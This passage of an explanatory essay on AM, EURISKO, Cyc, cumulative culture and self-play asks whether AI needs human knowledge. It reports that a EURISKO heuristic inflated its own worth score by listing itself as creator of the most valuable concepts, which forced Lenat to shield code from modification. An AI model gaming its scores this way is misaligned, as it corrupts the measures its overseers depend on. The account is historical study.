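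Douglas Lenat wanted a program with no set target. For his doctoral project of 1976, he wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept. Another was to try a more general version if examples were rare. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by its worth, and worked on the one with the highest score.

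AM arrived at addition by combining sets, and then used addition to arrive at multiplication. It found divisors by applying a heuristic about reversing interesting functions to multiplication, and a heuristic about extreme cases led it to the primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors. It also produced a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. But after about 200 discoveries it started to define concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and rose only slightly when Lenat added heuristics.

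Lenat explained this with a rough calculation. Each discovery used about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. With D discoveries and H heuristics, 24 × D = 24 × H, so AM runs out after about as many discoveries as it has heuristics. AM could not invent new heuristics, and its existing ones were about sets, so they worked less and less well as it moved further into arithmetic.

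In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor, Lenat also explained why AM had succeeded. AM made small changes to code in the programming language LISP, which fits mathematics closely. For example, a LISP test of whether two lists are equal compares their first items, then applies the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a test of whether the lists are equally long, which is the beginning of the idea of number. AM therefore had a good deal of mathematics built into it beyond its 115 listed concepts. But similar changes to the code for a heuristic almost always produced nonsense.

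Other researchers could not check much of this. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's thesis was too vague for anyone to rebuild AM from it, and Lenat conceded that he should have provided the code. He had also watched AM as it ran and had himself given its concepts names such as "prime numbers".

### EURISKO and the war game

In EURISKO, Lenat made heuristics into concepts that the program could change. EURISKO described every concept, whether a number, a weapon or a heuristic, with a list of labelled slots. One slot held the concept's worth, a number up to 1,000. Lenat split each heuristic across dozens of slots, so that a small change to one slot usually produced a meaningful new rule.

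EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a game of space battles. Entrants to its 1981 American championship designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, making some fifty decisions about each ship. Lenat had never played. He gave EURISKO 146 concepts from the game and left it running at night, designing fleets, simulating battles between them and drawing new rules from the results. Johnson puts the total at some 10,000 battles. When armour easily stopped energy guns, for instance, the worth of the energy gun dropped from 500 to 100. This was an early form of self-play, because each new fleet improved by beating the previous one.

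Most entrants brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In EURISKO's first match, the opponent destroyed 50 of these ships in four rounds but lost 19 of its own 20. EURISKO also had a tiny unarmed vessel that was almost impossible to hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat kept surviving. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. They then told Lenat they would end the tournament if he won a third time, so he withdrew.

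Lenat divided the credit for the win "60/40% Lenat/Eurisko", though popular versions of the story give it all to the program. Each morning he removed bad rules and encouraged promising ones, and he thought that neither he nor the program could have won alone. The forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the win reveals more about the game than about EURISKO, because the choice of fleet largely decided each battle, and any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. One commenter thought that Lenat had won, using EURISKO as a tool for tedious calculations.

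Lenat's starting design resembled the fleets of about twenty large ships that most people brought, so the search had moved a long way from what he supplied. But the human runner-up in 1981 had a fleet similar to EURISKO's final one, though less extreme, without any help from the program. Lenat never published the source code, so nobody outside his circle could examine it until it turned up in a Stanford archive after his death. The tournament is good evidence that a person and a program together can beat experts by simulating a game with exact rules, but much weaker evidence that EURISKO could discover things by itself.

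Simulated battles gave EURISKO a reliable verifier, but it judged its other ideas only by worth scores, which it could change. During one run, the worth of a new heuristic kept rising, and Lenat found that the heuristic searched for the most valuable concepts and entered its own name as their creator. He eventually had to protect part of the code from changes by the rest.

EURISKO's heuristics for inventing heuristics kept it productive for longer than AM, but eventually they too stopped producing anything useful, and Lenat saw no gain in adding another level.

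### A million facts before reading

Lenat thought people avoid running out of ideas in this way because they can borrow from everything else they know. A doctor might plan to encircle an infection like an enemy army, but only if he or she knows something about armies. AM and EURISKO had no knowledge outside their subjects to borrow from.

The obvious remedy was to have a program read. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains why he thought this would fail, using pairs of sentences like these:

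- "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". In the first, "they" are the police, and in the second the demonstrators.
- "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box". The first pen is an enclosure, and the second is for writing.

Grammar is no help, since it is the same in both sentences of each pair. Lenat believed that statistics about which words occur together could not help either. A reader needs to know what police and demonstrators usually want, and how big boxes and pens are. But books rarely mention such things, because writers assume everyone knows them. So reading can't give a program the common sense that it needs before it can read.

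Lenat believed that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows. He saw no way to start except to have people write the first million or so everyday facts by hand. The program would then have enough knowledge to learn more by reading, at first with help. Once it had read what people know, it would run its own experiments. He and his colleague Mary Shepherd began in 1984 at an industry research consortium, believing they had little chance of success.

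Cyc's builders started with encyclopedia articles, but soon realised that they should encode what encyclopedias leave out. Cyc's assertions include that a person has to be awake to eat, that nobody remembers events that have not happened yet, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

### How Cyc reasons

Cyc consists of a knowledge base of facts and rules, written in a formal language, and programs that draw inferences from it. The language is an extended form of logic that can express statements about other statements and what one person believes about another's wishes.

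Almost all everyday rules have exceptions. Lenat's team at first gave each assertion a number for how certain it was, such as 0.99982. This became unmanageable when dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules and adjusting the last decimal places to make one rule override another. The team instead treated each assertion as true by default and, where necessary, added that one was less likely than another. They also placed every assertion in at least one context, defined by its assumptions. To answer a question, Cyc collects the arguments for and against and compares them.

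Suppose Ann is facing Ben in a completely dark cellar, and someone asks Cyc whether she can see his nose. Lenat supplies the two rules needed to answer, and this report adds the people and the cellar.

1. In the everyday context, people can usually see each other's noses. This is an argument for yes.
2. In the context of total darkness, nobody can see anything. This is an argument for no.
3. The everyday context takes for granted that there is enough light, and the dark one does not. When Cyc brings the first rule into the cellar, it has to add this assumption, so the rule becomes "if there is enough light, Ann can see Ben's nose".
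4. There is no light, so the argument for yes fails and the answer is no.

If Ben switches on a lamp, the darkness rule no longer applies and the answer changes to yes. Nobody has to delete or correct either rule.

General rules can also replace a much larger number of specific ones. Cyc knew about 1,000 occupations, which form 999,000 ordered pairs, such as surgeon and mason. It covered these pairs with about a thousand rules of the form "surgeons are doctors", plus one rule that two occupations are probably unconnected unless one is a type of the other. Surgeons are doctors, masons are builders, and neither occupation is a type of the other, so Cyc can infer that surgeons are rarely masons.

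Because the language is so expressive, no program can draw every valid conclusion from it in a reasonable time. Cyc's developers added more than 1,000 specialised reasoning programs, each fast on one type of problem. The most general one was so slow that they eventually switched it off.

### Forty years of Cyc

By 1995 Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten assertions, which had taken a hundred person-years. Lenat formed a company, Cycorp, to continue the work. He repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon learn for itself:

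| Year | Lenat's expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | By 1995 Cyc would know enough to learn more easily by reading | In 1995 people were still writing its assertions |
| 1995 | Great progress in reading and learning within ten years | In 2006 a Cyc system for turning English into assertions was right about half the time |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help | About 30 million by the early 2020s |

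In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially done and ready for business. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in English, and Cyc would explain step by step why it had chosen each patient. This was useful, but people had to add new medical knowledge to make it work. It also resembled the expert systems that other companies had sold for decades, which apply specialists' rules within one field.

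Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the final total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and judges that the project failed because the promised breakthrough never came. The totals support this. The team produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and an average of about 15,000 after that (29 million divided by 1,900). The comparison is crude, because the later figure includes work for customers, and the cost of each new assertion seems to have fallen sharply after 2015. But people were still checking every new assertion by hand in 2023, and output per person-year rose far less than it should have if Cyc had begun to learn by reading.

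Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who worked with Lenat on his last paper, was milder in his judgement after Lenat's death, calling Cyc "neither a success nor a failure". He saw it as an experiment that never fully came together but had tackled the right problem. He added that very few AI companies last forty years. But Cycorp's survival is poor evidence for Lenat's theory, since customers could pay for a good expert system whether or not it was a step towards general intelligence. Cycorp's secrecy makes a fairer test difficult. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do.

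### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in 2008 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program ever built, and that Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. In Hanson's summary, the lesson was that researchers overrate architecture (the general design of a program), and that AI learns slowly mainly because it knows so little.

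Hanson quoted a 1993 statement by Lenat and Ramanathan Guha, a leading member of the Cyc team, that the bottleneck in AI is "Content". They thought researchers could make only limited progress by adjusting a program's architecture, implementation and way of representing facts while it contained hardly any facts, and that eventually someone had to put the knowledge in. Hanson accepted that Cyc held only a small part of common sense and gave little hope of human-level AI soon. But he thought no other collection came near Cyc in size, scope and integration, so if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's.

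Yudkowsky objected that written symbols are useless without the mental machinery people use to understand them. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is-capital-of" and "France" in the right order, but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. And a chimpanzee's brain, Yudkowsky added, is far more sophisticated than Cyc. The names in Cyc's assertions can hide this problem from a human reader. If "cat", "on" and "mat" were replaced with G1757, G1758 and G1759, the assertion could just as well be about a dog under a sofa.

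One reader of the debate answered that a single assertion with meaningless labels fits many situations, but each further assertion rules some out. If G1757 also has pupils of a certain shape, it is not a dog. With enough assertions, only one interpretation would remain, just as a long enough coded message has only one possible meaning. So the meaning could be there in principle, but whether any practical program could find it remains open.

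Another reader used Go to argue that information becomes knowledge only when something can use it. He wrote that hundreds of books could help a keen beginner become a strong amateur, yet nobody had managed to make a program play that well. AlphaGo Zero later played far better without the books. That result weakens the case for hand-coding knowledge of Go, and in 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated what it implied beyond Go.

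Hanson also predicted that programs that could use Cyc would be feasible well before programs that could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc was more structured. Events have since tested this prediction, which Yudkowsky did not take for granted. Another participant asked whether an AI would really skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web.

### What language models changed

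Language models took roughly that route, gaining broad everyday knowledge from pretraining on ordinary text, without using Cyc. By 2023 even Lenat and Marcus thought ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding English.

This refutes Lenat's claim that a program has to begin with handwritten common sense before it can learn from text. He probably underestimated how much text reveals. Hardly any book may state that writing pens are smaller than boxes, but many sentences describe people putting pens into pockets and drawers, and a model that has learned the relative sizes can predict such sentences better. Cyc's developers were trying to write down facts that ordinary writing already reflects indirectly.

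The separate claim that AI needs a great deal of knowledge has held up much better. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world built in, then asks how to encode and use it. Language models encode knowledge in adjustable weights instead of the logical assertions used in Cyc, but that knowledge still comes from text that people wrote for other reasons. The success of language models is therefore strong evidence against encoding common sense by hand, but it doesn't show that a program could learn everything through self-play, without human knowledge.

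Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Content mattered as much as Hanson thought, though not in the form he expected. The design of the program mattered too, since all the text on the web would have been useless to EURISKO. But language models count against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's objection, because they developed much of the machinery for using words by training on words.

Defenders of Cyc can still argue that explicit knowledge is easier to check. Marcus complained in 2023 that language models could answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, and that Bard mixed truth with obvious nonsense in fluent paragraphs. Models have improved greatly since, so his examples are weak evidence about current ones. Still, a model's fluent answer lacks the chain of assertions that Cyc could show to a doctor. In their last paper, from July 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed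 combining the two approaches, with a language model translating English into Cyc's formal language and Cyc reasoning about the result step by step.

Combining Cyc with a language model would give the knowledge base a smaller job than Lenat had planned. It would check the model's answers, much as a proof checker checks proofs in mathematics, and the model would supply most of the breadth. Checking is harder outside mathematics, because a rule that is true only by default can't prove an answer wrong. Cyc would also need an assertion about whatever the model was discussing, and people would have to write or check it.

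### Built-in structure without built-in facts

People can also build knowledge into a program through its design. Marcus argued in 2018 that AlphaZero had a good deal of built-in structure, despite its reputation for learning from nothing. Its designers supplied the rules, the tree search and a type of neural network that detects the same local patterns anywhere on a board. AlphaZero did not have to learn that players take turns, or to consider the opponent's reply before choosing a move.

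This is the same kind of help that AM got from LISP, where the form of the code already suited the subject. It weakens the claim that self-play starts from a blank slate, but it gives little support to Cyc, whose builders wrote in particular facts about surgeons, noses and peanut butter. Even MuZero, which planned without being given the rules, had its search method built in. The experiments therefore show that self-play can replace expert knowledge of a game, but not that it can produce a method of planning ahead.

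## The case from human culture

Lenat's team wrote human knowledge into a program by hand, but people get most of their knowledge from other people, by watching, asking and copying. Some anthropologists and psychologists think this explains why humans can do so many different things. On their view, much of the apparent generality of the human brain lies in words, tools, number systems and methods that earlier generations worked out. This inheritance is called cumulative culture, and a program that learned alone would have to reinvent all of it.

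A kayak is a typical product of cumulative culture. Its construction is hard to understand fully even with modern science, yet people in small villages developed it without libraries or laboratories. Each builder could copy a boat that already worked and had to add at most one small improvement.

### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compare this process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, each generation keeps the better modifications and drops the worse ones. The ratchet needs invention to move it forward and accurate copying to stop it from slipping back.

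Copying can give people skills they would not have found alone. When researchers asked 40 four-year-olds to build something very tall, the children did not think of a tripod, an efficient design, but they could build one after an adult showed them how. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, which reports the experiment, cautions that an adult might well invent the tripod without help. It also found no ratchet effect, the accumulation of improvements as people learn from one another, among young children, so the effect seems to require more than human brains and the company of other humans.

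Researchers disagree about whether other apes copy in this way. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020), in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, argue that ape traditions consist largely or entirely of behaviours that each ape could reinvent for itself. If so, chimpanzee groups have habits but do not build on them from one generation to the next. However, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024) reports that chimpanzees learned from others a skill they had failed to invent.

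In the laboratory, chains of people have improved paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets by passing them on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a 2024 review, concludes that improvement is more likely when people can teach or talk to each other, and when groups are large or only partly connected. Partial connection can help because separate groups try different things before comparing results.

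### The collective brain

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, the biologist Peter Richerson and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna have developed these ideas into a theory of how societies invent. Henrich and Muthukrishna call a society a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares innovators to neurons, because an innovation does not depend on one particular innovator, just as a thought does not depend on one particular neuron. Most large advances come from luck and combining existing ideas. A society will therefore invent more if its members meet more people, copy more accurately and have more varied ideas to combine.

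The theory implies that a group can become too small to keep what it knows. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich put this into a model. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, but copies vary, and a few turn out better than the original. If β measures the variation, the group's average skill changes in each generation by

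Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with N, because a larger group is more likely to contain a lucky learner whom everyone can copy next time. If β is 1, the two terms balance at about 616 people for a fairly easy skill (α = 7) and about 4,550 for a harder one (α = 9). In a population of 4,000, the easy skill would keep improving and the hard one would slowly decline, even if nobody became less intelligent.

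Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, with a much simpler set of tools than people had on the mainland. Archaeologists have found older bone tools on the island, but the Tasmanians no longer used bone tools or caught fish. Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

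The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed this in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend on their environment and how they get food, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their circumstances. Vaesen and colleagues objected more broadly in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), finding little support for the predicted link in the records of hunter-gatherer societies. Tasmania is a single case in which population, climate and diet all changed over thousands of years, so it cannot settle the question. The laboratory groups are better evidence that larger groups do better, but they worked on simple tasks for only minutes or hours.

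### A wheel that nobody understood better

Boyd and his colleagues also tested whether a technology can improve without its makers understanding it any better. In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), they asked people to slide four weights along a wheel's spokes to make it roll down a sloping rail as fast as possible. According to the study's announcement by CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel is faster when the weights are close to the axle, and it accelerates more when its centre of mass starts higher up.

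The participants worked in chains of five, and each person saw results from the one before. They also took a test in which they predicted how the speeds would compare in each of ten pairs of wheels. Five pairs differed in how far the weights were from the axle, and five in the position of the centre of mass. As the researchers had predicted, the wheels got faster along the chain while the test scores stayed the same.

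In other chains, people could also pass on a theory of how the wheel worked. This did not noticeably change how fast the wheel improved. Most people noticed only one of the two factors, and those who inherited such a theory explored a narrower range of designs. Derex and colleagues found that this also affected what they came to understand.

The experiment shows that selective copying can produce some of the improvements that people usually credit to intelligence. But a wheel with four sliding weights is simple enough to improve by trial and error, and other researchers have contested the general conclusion. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* mentions a second study, with the same kind of wheel, in which understanding did speed up improvement. *Shared intentionality* adds that knowing the reasons for a design matters once circumstances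 change. If the rail became rougher or the weights heavier, someone who knew only the best positions for the old wheel would have little basis for choosing new ones. This objection matters for general intelligence, which people need most when an inherited solution no longer works.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans were simply more intelligent than other apes, even small children should do better than them on most kinds of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who could not yet read and had not been to school. Some of the 16 tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a tool. The others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

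The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time, and the two ape species were right between 33% and 36% of the time. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from other people, which appear early and give children access to their culture's knowledge. On this account, human adults are much better than chimpanzees at physics because they have spent years learning from other people.

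Later results make the equal physical scores harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found, to their surprise, that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all score about the same, the battery may be too crude to detect differences in physical reasoning.

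The study also compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. A human brain has many years of growth left at two and a half, so some of the later improvement could come from growth as well as teaching. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, since a human gave the test. The study is therefore good evidence that children are unusually well prepared to learn from others, but much weaker evidence that the human brain is otherwise unexceptional.

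### Chollet's civilisation

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, applied the cultural argument to AI in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay disputes the idea that an AI slightly more intelligent than a human could rapidly redesign itself into something vastly more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

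Chollet argued that human intelligence is mostly "not in our brain but in our civilization". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and faced few mentally demanding problems. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. Today's most intelligent people do not take over the world or solve its great unsolved problems by themselves. Billions of brains solve hard problems by working over thousands of years with books, mathematics and computers, so he expected civilisation as a whole, rather than any single mind, to produce superhuman AI.

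Wild children are poor evidence that intelligence needs other people to develop. There have been few cases, and neglect or a disability from birth could explain much of the harm. Yudkowsky's answer would hold even if the cases were sound. Human babies have always grown up among other people, so the human brain could evolve to depend on company, just as the part of it that handles vision depends on light reaching the eyes in childhood. That dependence does not prove that every possible mind would need company.

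Yudkowsky also questioned how well groups think. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky's explanation is that speech is slow, so a thousand brains achieve far less than one brain with a thousand times the capacity. That is a fair point about groups working at the same moment, but Kasparov had learned from other people's books and games, so his win was also a success for chess culture.

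Yudkowsky's strongest objection is that chimpanzees also have a body, an environment and a group to learn from, yet they have not built a civilisation. Part of what allowed humans to build one must therefore be a difference in their brains, and if one change in the brain could have such a large effect, a further change might too.

Most defenders of culture can accept the first half of this, since Herrmann and colleagues propose an inborn difference, but they dispute its size and kind. If humans differ mainly in being good at learning from each other, an isolated machine with a better brain would still have no one to learn from. Culture may also have helped produce the brain, so the difference in brains need not have come first. According to *Animal and human innovation*, Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that human brains became so large partly through feedback, in which social life and culture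 favored brains that could learn more, and larger brains then supported more culture.

The timing of human history suggests that culture caused the later advances. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relays an argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope that people seem to have had modern brains about 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. Modern brains alone were not enough to produce farming during the 50,000 years in between, when people were slowly building up the means to accumulate knowledge.

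### Did civilisation play against itself?

The best reply to the whole cultural argument is that, although people learn nearly everything from others, humanity had no outside teacher. Yudkowsky wrote that civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since people did not learn from aliens. If humanity collectively invented a culture that no one person could reinvent, then a large enough group of programs might do the same without any human data.

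The comparison with AlphaGo Zero holds in some respects and fails in others.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Human civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals and partners | Versions of one network | Very many different people, in many groups |
| What passes to the next generation | Network weights, copied exactly | Tools, habits, speech and writing, copied with errors |
| What decides success | The rules of Go | Partly other people, partly nature |
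| What there is to discover | Good ways to play Go | Anything in the physical world |

Much of human life within a group resembles self-play. Merchants, armies and lawyers face opponents of roughly their own ability who learn from defeat. Children copy adults and then compete with each other. In chess, fashion and much of politics, success depends only on doing better than other people.

But whether a kayak floats, a crop grows, a bridge holds or a medicine works does not depend on what people believe. The physical world thus gave people a verifier they had not made. Where they ignored it, their shared errors could last a very long time. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, each generation learning the practice from the last, until nineteenth-century physicians began to count how many patients recovered. Tesauro warned of the same kind of shared blind spot in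 self-play.

Civilisation is a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence needs an outside teacher. But it does not support the claim that the learners could be confined to a simulator, because people tested their beliefs against the real world. The people who built civilisation also differed from one another and lived in groups that tried different things, whereas AlphaGo Zero trained one network against itself. A closer imitation would be a large, varied population of programs that could test their beliefs against something real. They would also need the ability to learn, which people got from evolution.

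### Generations of reinforcement learners

Researchers have begun to build small versions of such a culture. One requirement is that a program can learn by watching another. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023), an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world learned to follow an expert to a series of goals in the right order. The expert was sometimes absent during training, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. This was transmission from one expert to one student, with no further generations.

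Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) extended the chain of generations in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They counted the result as a success only if the last of G generations, each trained for T steps, did better than a single agent trained for all G × T steps. Otherwise, training one agent for longer would have worked at least as well.

In their main training method, every generation starts from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did. The best agent from the previous generation acts in the same environment as the new agent. At first the new agent can always see the older one, but the chance of seeing it falls steadily to zero by the end of training. The new agent earns reward only for doing the task, so it learns to copy when copying helps.

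The tasks all involve finding hidden information. In one, the agent predicts the digits of an unknown sequence, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake. After one round of inheritance, agents did better than a single agent trained for as long as five generations. In another task, the agent moves around a 7 by 7 grid, sees only the nine squares in front of it and has to visit three kinds of goal in an order it does not know. The chain of agents did better on this task than a single agent trained for as long as four rounds of inheritance.

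In a second method, the weights stay fixed and each agent learns a new sequence, grid or set of cities within its working memory over several attempts. The agents first had to learn how to learn from others, so Cook and colleagues trained them beside a demonstrator that had access to the answer, and deliberately corrupted some of the demonstrator's information. Agents relied on a demonstrator that was too accurate and explored too little, but if it was too random, they never learned to watch it. With an intermediate amount of error, each generation improved on the last, and on the digit task the later generations outperformed the demonstrator they had trained with. Improvements can accumulate in this way only if agents both copy earlier generations and explore for themselves.

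The results of Cook and colleagues count against Yudkowsky's view that it is a human weakness for every newborn to have to start again, one that a program could avoid by copying its knowledge. Agents with one long life settled too early on habits formed at the start, a known problem called primacy bias. A fresh learner that could watch its predecessor avoided this. Resetting the last two layers of a single agent's network also helped, so part of the benefit comes from repairing a defect in the training method. Agents that combined resetting with inheritance did best.

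The experiment also doesn't fit neatly into either culture or self-play. In the main method, the agents' only teachers were earlier versions of themselves, but the agents didn't compete. However, the researchers chose the best agent of each generation for the next one to watch, and they kept the digit sequence the same across generations. Nothing in the results suggests that these agents would invent anything outside the task.

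### Can language models have a culture?

Language models receive human culture all at once, through pretraining. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving team, told Patel that the models still lacked a culture of their own. He imagined a model writing a book for other models to read and build on. He said they also lacked an equivalent of self-play, in which one model would set harder and harder problems for another. He had seen no convincing example of either, and thought the models might not be ready. He called them "savant kids", with perfect memories but the understanding of young children.

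Several research teams have looked for a culture of this kind. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, used groups of small models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The models solved mathematics problems, checked each other's answers, kept the approved solutions in a shared memory and then trained on them. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points and came closer to those of models with more than 70 billion weights. Zhuang removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the checking was the main source of the ratchet. This fits the bloodletting example, since a group that passes on unchecked ideas accumulates mistakes as well. However, checking is comparatively easy in mathematics.

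Even capable models do not automatically accumulate culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes populations of language-model agents that can make lasting artifacts that others can find and extend. The agents built up a culture, with norms and institutions, only when environmental pressure, limits on what each agent could do and shared artifacts reinforced each other. Under other conditions, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. Greater scale, intelligence or creativity alone was not enough. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages to communicate with each other, and some of these spread to weaker models that could not have invented them. This resembles the example of the four-year-olds and the tripod.

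All these models were trained on a vast amount of human writing before the experiments began, so the experiments can show that a population of programs extends an existing culture, but not that it could start one.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives the most precise measurements of what such a culture loses. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one, two lamps show how to set two dials before pressing a button. An agent scores from 0 to 5 in each "life" it plays in a world. In a chain, eight agents play one life each, and each leaves the next a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent plays all eight lives and remembers everything. An agent that starts with a 300-character note written by the world's designer nearly always does well, so the limit leaves enough room for the rules.

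All six models that Liu tested did worse as a chain. After eight generations, a chain had learned about as much as one agent had after two and a half to four lives. To find the cause, Liu changed what the agents could read. These are the average scores of one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, over the last four lives in the ten worlds where its chain lost most:

| How knowledge passed from life to life | Score |
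|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on records of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The full records, with no note | 4.29 |
| One agent with its own memory | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did not lower the score. Writing one short summary lowered it by 0.82 points, and summarising earlier summaries lowered it by another 1.82, which is 70% of the total loss. This happened because a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Some rules become clear only after several lives, and an agent that has seen one life doesn't know which details to write down for the others.

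Human chains seem to do better. In a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, which Liu's design follows, chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games with two lives each and left messages for the next player. They learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But each of Liu's agents had only one life and faced a different layout from the one before it, so it could not reuse a successful route. Liu has not yet tested people in the same worlds.

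The different layouts also explain why Liu's chains struggled while the chains of wheel-builders succeeded. The wheel-builders' rail never changed, so a fast wheel was still fast for the next person, who could copy it without knowing why it worked. In Liu's worlds only the rule carried over, and someone had to understand it before anyone could pass it on.

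## The case for human data first and practice second

Most developers of leading AI systems train a program on human text before it starts to practise. This pretraining gives the program language, concepts and methods, along with a rough sense of which problems people consider worth solving. Reinforcement learning then rewards the program for solving problems. Because the reward depends on whether a solution passes a verifier's check, not on how closely it resembles a human example, the program can in principle become better than the people whose writing it learned from.

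DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on human games and then through self-play, but it later dropped the human games. Supporters of human data reply that Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch, because even a player who moves at random wins some games.

### When success is too rare to reward

In most subjects other than Go, a random program never succeeds, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. Chen and Jiang (2026) explain in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that if a program is rewarded only when its whole proof is correct, an attempt that goes wrong at the last step earns as little as nonsense.

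Suppose that a theorem has a proof of ten steps, that the program chooses each step from 1,000 possibilities, and that only one choice is right each time. A program that chooses at random finds the proof once in 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ attempts. At a billion attempts a second, this would take about 30 trillion years on average. The odds change enormously for a program that already has some idea of what to do:

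| Chance of choosing the right step | Chance of a correct ten-step proof |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 30% | 1 in 169,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 80% | 1 in 9 |

Pretraining can move a program from the first row to the second, and practice can improve it from there. One success in 169,000 attempts is enough to learn from, and any improvement in choosing single steps compounds over all ten. These invented numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat, since most theorems have more than one proof.

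A supporter of self-play would start with easier theorems. A random program would find a one-step proof about once in 1,000 attempts, learn from it and move on to two steps. This could work in principle, but the program needs a supply of theorems that get gradually harder, and nearly all the theorems it could state are uninteresting. Lenat's program AM, for example, drifted into studying numbers that are both odd and even. Textbooks contain problems of every difficulty, all of which somebody thought worth setting. Some language models now write their own problems, but they too start from human text.

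### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, combines a pretrained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, November 2025).

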